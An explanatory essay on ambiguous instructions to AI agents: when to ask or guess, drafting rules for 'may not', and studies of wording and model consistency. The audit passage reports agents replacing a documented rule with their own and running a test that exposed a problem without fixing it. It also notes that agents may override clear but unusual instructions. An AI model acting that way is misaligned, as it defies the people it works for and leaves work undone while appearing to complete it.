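Suppose an agent clearing a disk receives the instruction "Do not delete all files". It assigns a 95% probability to the reading that lets it delete most of them, and 5% to the reading that it must keep every file. The files have no backup, and replacing them would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Asking takes two minutes. The expected loss from deleting without asking is 0.05 × 2,400 = 120 minutes, so the agent should ask. Deleting without asking would be better only if the probability of the first reading were more than 99.9%.

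Suppose someone asks for a list "sorted by date", which could mean newest or oldest first. The agent estimates a 40% chance of choosing the wrong order, but the user can reverse the list in half a minute, and asking a question would take one minute. The expected time lost by guessing is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 minutes, so the agent should guess. This holds however unsure the agent is, because asking takes longer than fixing a wrong guess.

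The more likely reading isn't always the better guess. If the agent keeps every file when the author wanted space, someone may lose 30 minutes dealing with a full disk. The expected loss from keeping the files is therefore 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 minutes, far below the 120 minutes for deleting them. Asking is still best if it takes two minutes. But if the author is asleep and waiting would take hours, the agent should keep the files, even though deleting most of them is the more likely reading.

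The rule assumes that the answer will be clear. If the agent has a probability *e* of misunderstanding the answer, asking is worthwhile only if (*p* − *e*) × *L* > *c*. If a user answers "So you don't want me to keep the backups?" with only "no", *e* could be as large as *p*.

Estimating *p* is also hard. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Asking the user a question can reduce only the first kind. If the instruction to suspend a supplier is clear but the agent cannot determine which tool does so, the user may be unable to help.

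### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior. The 2025 versions tell models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking, and to consider small steps that make mistakes easier to undo, such as sharing a tentative plan. If nobody is available to answer, models should normally proceed and state their assumptions, unless a mistake could have serious consequences. They should also ask for confirmation before causing significant side effects that the user may not expect.

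Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It adds that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time during long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But Claude should take special care with destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

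Under both documents, the agent should ask before deleting the files and probably shouldn't ask about the order of a list. OpenAI puts more emphasis on whether someone can answer, and Anthropic on when to pause. Neither company gives a numerical threshold or special rules for opposite readings, so the model has to judge the probabilities and consequences itself.

### Between asking and guessing

An agent can often reduce the cost of a mistake without waiting for an answer.

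An agent told to "sanction the supplier" can state its interpretation before acting, by writing "I'm about to suspend the supplier" and giving the user a few minutes to object. The message should avoid the word "sanction", which would sound right to the user whether they meant "approve" or "penalize". Silence is weak evidence of agreement because the user may not have seen the message.

An agent can do a dry run, which shows what it would do without doing it. If the instruction is "Do not delete all files", the preview "This will delete nine of the ten files" shows how the agent interpreted it, even to a user who never noticed that the sentence was ambiguous. Someone has to read the preview, so a dry run takes about as much of a person's time as a question, but it can also expose mistakes that the agent wouldn't have thought to ask about.

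The agent could take a reversible action first, such as moving the files to cheaper storage for 30 days before deleting them. If restoring them took ten minutes, the expected time lost to a wrong reading would fall from 120 minutes to half a minute, and the agent could go ahead without asking. Moving them to another folder on the same disk would be just as reversible, but it wouldn't free any space. Some actions, such as telling a supplier that it has won a contract, have no reversible version.

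### Finding the answer without asking

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should treat an instruction as evidence of the outcome the user wants and work out the rest from the project. In the paper's example, payments keep timing out and a user asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most of those payments went through, so an agent that simply followed the instruction would charge customers twice.

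The researchers built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. Shortened instructions covered at most two of the five. Compared with full instructions, they lowered the success rates of the eight strongest models by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%.

On their first attempt, these models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to follow it literally. Making them plan before acting didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested. In an audit of 100 failures, 25 agents had replaced a documented rule with one of their own, and 21 had run a test that showed the problem but never fixed it.

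An agent can sometimes work out which of two opposite readings is meant in the same way, for instance by checking whether the supplier has just failed an audit. This saves the user a question, but the agent is still inferring what the author meant, and the author usually knows. Asking is safer when a mistake would be serious. An agent that treats instructions as evidence of what the author wants may also override a clear but unusual instruction.

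### The case against frequent questions

Clarifying questions interrupt people, and many are unnecessary. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, asks questions when the programs a model writes for the same task behave differently. In the CONTRA experiments, only 17% of its questions on average matched a missing detail. Programs can differ because one has a bug, even when the instruction is clear.

Because instructions with opposite readings are rare, even an assistant that is good at recognising them could ask mostly needless questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that one instruction in 1,000 has opposite readings, and that an assistant recognises 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of clear instructions. Out of 1,000 instructions, it would ask about 50 clear ones and, on average, 0.9 ambiguous ones, so about 98% of its questions would be needless. Users who keep getting such questions may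 start to approve everything without reading, including requests where the instruction really was ambiguous.

Better detection would help, and so would asking only when a mistake would be serious. If 1% of instructions lead to actions that the assistant can't undo, and it asks only when one of those seems unclear, needless questions would fall from about one in 20 instructions to about one in 2,000. The assistant would still guess wrong on some other instructions, but someone could reverse those mistakes.

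## "May not" in technical standards and rules for writing with one reading

When an instruction has only one reading, a model doesn't have to guess what it means or ask for clarification. Writers of technical standards have long aimed for such sentences, because laboratories and factories in many countries have to apply the same text in the same way. These writers have had particular trouble with the phrase "may not."

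"The laboratory may not refrigerate the samples" can forbid refrigeration or leave the choice to the laboratory. As in "All files must not be deleted", the difference lies in what "not" applies to. Let P mean "the rules permit that" and R mean "the laboratory refrigerates the samples":

- Ban: ¬P(R). The rules do not permit refrigeration.
- Option: P(¬R). The rules permit the laboratory to skip refrigeration.

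Most readers of ordinary English would read "may not" as a ban. A laboratory that never refrigerates its samples obeys both readings. But if a model audits a laboratory that does refrigerate them, it has to fail the laboratory under one reading of the standard and pass it under the other.

### Three editions with three rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a set of drafting rules, Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives. In the fifth edition, ISO/IEC (2004) told drafters to write "shall not" instead of "may not" for a ban, and "need not" for something optional.

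In the eighth edition, from 2018, ISO/IEC replaced "need not" with "may not" and defined it as "it is not required that". In a standard drafted under that edition, the sentence about the samples means that refrigeration is optional, though an outsider would read it as a ban.

That meaning lasted for one edition. In the ninth, ISO/IEC (2021) wrote that "negative permissions are ambiguous and should not be used". Drafters must now either say what is permitted or write a requirement or recommendation not to do something. Slides by IEC (2021) call this a clarification, although it withdrew a form that the previous edition had introduced. DIN Media's catalogue page *ISO/IEC Directives* (2021) still listed the ninth edition as current in December 2025.

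| Edition | Form for a ban | Form for "not required" | Status of "may not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, 2004 | shall not | need not | Wrong for a ban |
| Eighth, 2018 | shall not | may not | Means "not required" |
| Ninth, 2021 | shall not | None; say what is permitted | Withdrawn |

Under the new rule, negative permissions "should not be used". In the Directives, "should not" means undesirable but not prohibited, so this wording alone would still allow them. But the foreword describes them as no longer permitted, and a separate clause rules them out by excluding every verbal form that isn't in the tables.

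The copyright pages of the 2004 and 2021 editions both use "You may not copy" to ban copying the file for other purposes without written permission. This wording doesn't break any drafting rule, because a copyright notice isn't a provision of a standard, but it shows how natural the ordinary meaning is even to the organisations that tried to replace it.

To interpret "may not" in a standard, a model needs information from outside the sentence, including whether ISO/IEC drafting rules apply, which edition applies, and whether the drafter followed it. The publication date might not identify the edition, because that depends on when the draft was registered. The eighth edition covered drafts registered after 1 October 2018, and the ninth covered those registered after 1 October 2021. A drafter who wrote "may not" in 2010 was probably breaking the rules and meant a ban.

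Looking up "may not" can also mislead a model. OASIS, which develops software standards, publishes its own guide to such words. As updated on 8 April 2021, *Keyword Guidelines for OASIS Specifications and Standards* (Durusau and Knight, 2021) gives the meaning of "may not" from the eighth edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2. ISO/IEC withdrew that meaning the following month, so a model that retrieved only the guide would apply an outdated rule.

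### What fixed keywords settle

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes standards for the internet, marks the strength of a rule with keywords in capitals. Durusau and Knight give the definitions. MUST NOT is an absolute prohibition. SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for good reasons, once the implementer has weighed the consequences. MAY makes something truly optional. The IETF system avoids the ambiguity of "may not" by leaving MAY NOT out of its keywords.

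These words count as keywords only in capitals. In ISO/IEC standards, capitals make no difference, and "must" describes a constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature, rather than a requirement. The ISO/IEC Directives give the example, among others, that all fish must maintain a balance of salt and water to stay healthy.

"The device must not transmit during the test" is not a requirement under either IETF or ISO/IEC rules. The IETF keyword is "MUST NOT", in capitals, and ISO/IEC uses "must" for constraints that come from outside the document. In a company's prompt, the same sentence would be a ban. If software converts a specification to lower case before a model reads it, the IETF keywords lose their capitals and no longer count as keywords.

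People who write prompts could borrow the method by defining a few words at the top and using them consistently. This would help anyone who has to check the prompt later. Any improvement in how often models obey could be small, since Tang found no measurable difference between terse tags and full sentences in coding tests.

Keywords set how strict a rule is, but not what it covers. "All files MUST NOT be deleted" has the same two readings as before, and "The agent MUST sanction the supplier" could still mean either approving the supplier or penalizing it.

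### Advice from requirements engineering

Requirements engineers, who write down what software has to do, have paid more attention to scope. In *The Syntactically Dangerous All and Plural in Specifications* (2005), Berry and Kamsties warn against combining "all" with plural nouns. In an invented example, "All managers approve all large refunds" doesn't show whether a refund needs one manager's approval or every manager's. They recommend the singular, as in "One manager approves each large refund".

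This advice is more about groups than negation. "Every file must not be deleted" is just as ambiguous as the version with "all files". The handbook on ambiguity by Berry, Kamsties and Krieger recommends putting "only" directly before the words it limits, and the same principle can apply to "not".

ISO/IEC adds two rules that prompt writers could use. One is to word the same provision the same way every time, without synonyms, partly because software may process the text. The other is to include only requirements that someone can verify objectively, which rules out phrases like "sufficiently strong". Asking how to verify a rule can also expose a second reading. To write a test for "All files must not be deleted", for example, a tester has to decide whether deleting nine files out of ten would pass.

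None of these rules helps an author who doesn't notice the problem. They are also meant for trained drafters, and most people who give instructions to a model have never read a drafting manual.

### Which queries go with worse answers

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied how the wording of questions relates to the quality of answers, using 369,837 queries from 13 collections of test questions. GPT-4o labelled each query for features that confuse people, such as negation and words with several senses, then wrote six paraphrases of the query and answered them. The study used an automatic score to identify wrong answers, and classed a query as "safe" if none of its six answers were wrong, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were.

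About 18% of the queries lacked specificity, a category that includes queries with several plausible interpretations and nothing to choose between them. About 16% had complex clauses. The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of landing in a worse category with and without each feature, holding the other features constant. The last column is a rank correlation that ignores the other features.

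| Feature | Odds ratio | Rank correlation with worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 0.27 |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Negation | 1.36 | 0.03 |
| Words with several senses | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| A clear, checkable answer exists | 0.33 | −0.23 |

Suppose, for illustration, that a query has a 20% chance of being risky, or odds of 0.25. Negation is associated with a moderate difference, since multiplying those odds by 1.36 gives 0.34, or a 25% chance. Lack of specificity is associated with a large difference, since multiplying the original odds by 2.38 gives about 0.60, or a 37% chance.

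The paper describes negation inconsistently. Its introduction lists complex negation among the features with minimal association, which fits the tiny correlation. Its later analysis treats negation as a risk, which fits the odds ratio. The two measures can differ because one of them adjusts for the remaining features.

These figures don't show that a "not" causes wrong answers. The odds ratios in the table don't adjust for the type of task, which made a large difference. When the model had to answer without a supporting passage or a list of options, 45% of queries were risky, compared with 8% when the answer was in a passage it was given. Leaving out one dataset at a time didn't change the direction of the main effects, but that doesn't rule out every other explanation.

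The associations are hard to interpret. Queries labelled as having complex clauses did worse, while queries in which a parser counted more clauses did better. Also, if GPT-4o dropped or moved a "not" while rewriting a query, the bad paraphrase could make the original look risky.

Watson and colleagues recommend adding details such as time and place, stating the purpose, and making clear which sense of a word is meant. They did not rewrite any queries to test this advice. The advice about words with several senses rests on one of the weaker associations. The feature behind it covers ordinary ambiguous words like "Java", for which a wrong guess usually produces an irrelevant answer rather than an opposite action.

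### Six instructions rewritten

Rewriting an ambiguous instruction forces its author to choose a meaning. The table gives a version for each intention.

| Original | Revised for one intention | Revised for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction the supplier | Suspend the supplier | Approve the supplier |
| All files must not be deleted | Keep every file | Keep at least one file; you can delete the rest |
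| Do not cancel the order and refund the customer | Refund the customer and do not cancel the order | Do not cancel the order, and do not refund the customer |
| No warning is too minor to ignore | Send every warning to staff, however minor | You can close any warning without telling staff |
| The laboratory may not refrigerate the samples | The laboratory shall not refrigerate the samples | The laboratory may leave the samples unrefrigerated |
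| Do not delete files unless someone objects | Delete a file only after its owner agrees in writing | Keep any file that nobody objects to losing |

Only reasoning supports replacing a contronym, since no published experiment compares how models act on contronyms and on their replacements. "Suspend", for example, can't mean "approve", so using it removes one source of error. If models tend to choose a word's more common sense, replacing the word should help most when the writer intends the rarer one.

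There is good evidence that people disagree about what sentences like "All files must not be deleted" mean. Naming the wanted action, as in "Keep every file", avoids this ambiguity because it leaves no negation whose scope could be unclear. Tests on coding agents and answer lengths gave mixed evidence on whether models follow positive instructions better.

Moving the negation can rule out a second reading. In "Refund the customer and do not cancel the order", the "not" comes after the refund and can't apply to it. This argument is based on grammar, and nobody seems to have measured whether this wording changes what agents do.

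Simplifying the sentence about warnings is the revision with the most direct support. In tests by Amouyal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave the literal answer far more often for sentences with simpler grammar than for depth-charge sentences. A plain sentence about warnings should therefore be much more likely to be read literally. The support is still indirect, because the tests used comprehension questions, not instructions to an agent.

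**Avoiding "may not".** Both revisions follow the method in the ninth edition of the Directives. ISO/IEC calls negative permissions ambiguous but cites no test of readers, so the claim rests on professional judgement. That judgement carries some weight because ISO/IEC withdrew the form after a single edition.

**Adding examples.** The instruction about objections also needed a new fact, because the original doesn't explain what counts as consent. The author could add two examples:

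- Follows the rule: the owner replies "Yes, delete it", and the agent deletes the file.
- Breaks the rule: nobody replies for a week, and the agent deletes the file.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that examples can influence how models interpret a sentence, although they tested older models on translating sentences into logic. Rana found that naming a forbidden word sometimes makes a model more likely to use it, so the example of a violation could make a violation more likely. An author could try the prompt with and without that example and keep the version that works better.

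### Asking a model to look for second readings

A simple program can catch some ambiguous instructions before anyone uses them. It could search for contronyms from a list, for "may not", for "all" or "every" followed by "not", and for "not" followed by "because" or "unless". It would flag many harmless sentences, but a writer can dismiss each one in a few seconds without interrupting an agent at work. It would also miss any pattern it wasn't written to find.

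A language model could look more widely, but its judgement may depend on how the author asks. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this for legal interpretation. Some American judges have asked chatbots what ordinary people mean by a term in a legal text. In one case, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance.

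The researchers took 138 invented insurance disputes for which more than 1,300 people had already said whether the policy covered the loss. They asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways. The plainest was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others reversed the options, inserted "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 model-dispute pairs. Three models each gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plain question, so their answers can't have depended on the facts.

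That figure understates how consistent the best model was. GPT-4 was unanimous on only five of the 138 disputes, but it gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of them. Some of the wordings are also hard for people. "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered?" is easy to get wrong, and "yes" is an ambiguous answer to "Is John not covered?" The four most troublesome wordings produced 67% of the minority verdicts. Without them, models were still unanimous in only 33% of cases, so confusing negatives explain only part of the instability.

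Agreement with people was moderate at best. After the researchers used the human data to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", GPT-4's answers to the plain question predicted the human majority in 83% of the disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, an artist filled a bathtub with paint to dip sculptures, and the tub cracked. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of people did.

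The models were all old by late 2026 standards, with GPT-4 and Llama 3 among the strongest. The researchers also took each verdict from the probabilities of the first word, which left the models no room to reason. Current models may well be steadier, but the study still shows why one answer to one question is weak evidence about what a text means. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the result rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. An author who hopes a draft is clear could do the same without realising it.

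A model asked directly whether an instruction is ambiguous may also flag clear instructions, as Claude 3.5 did in tests by Yang and colleagues.

It is probably better to ask the model what the instruction permits in a specific case. For "All files must not be deleted", the author could describe a disk with ten files and ask whether the agent may delete nine of them. The author should write down the expected answer first and compare it with the model's. If they differ, either the model has made a mistake or the text has a reading that the author missed, and both are worth knowing before an agent acts on the instruction.

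Repeating the question in fresh conversations can reveal a less common reading, but a handful of runs isn't enough. If a model chooses one reading in a share *p* of independent runs and the other in the rest, then:

P(all *n* runs agree) = *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.9, five runs all agree about 59% of the time, and 20 runs all agree about 12% of the time. With *p* = 0.99, 20 runs all agree about 82% of the time. If a model never produces the second reading, its runs will always agree, so agreement can't prove that a sentence has only one reading.

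Disagreement can also mislead, since models sometimes change their answer to a clear question when it is reworded. The author can check for this by asking the same questions about an unambiguous version, such as "Keep every file". If the answers vary just as much, the model is inconsistent and the original may be fine. If they vary only for the original, the sentence probably needs rewriting.

A colleague can also answer the question about the ten files, and can supply readings that a model lacks. The most useful colleague doesn't already know what the author wants, and ideally has a different dialect or first language. A British reader would question "table the motion" where an American author saw nothing wrong.
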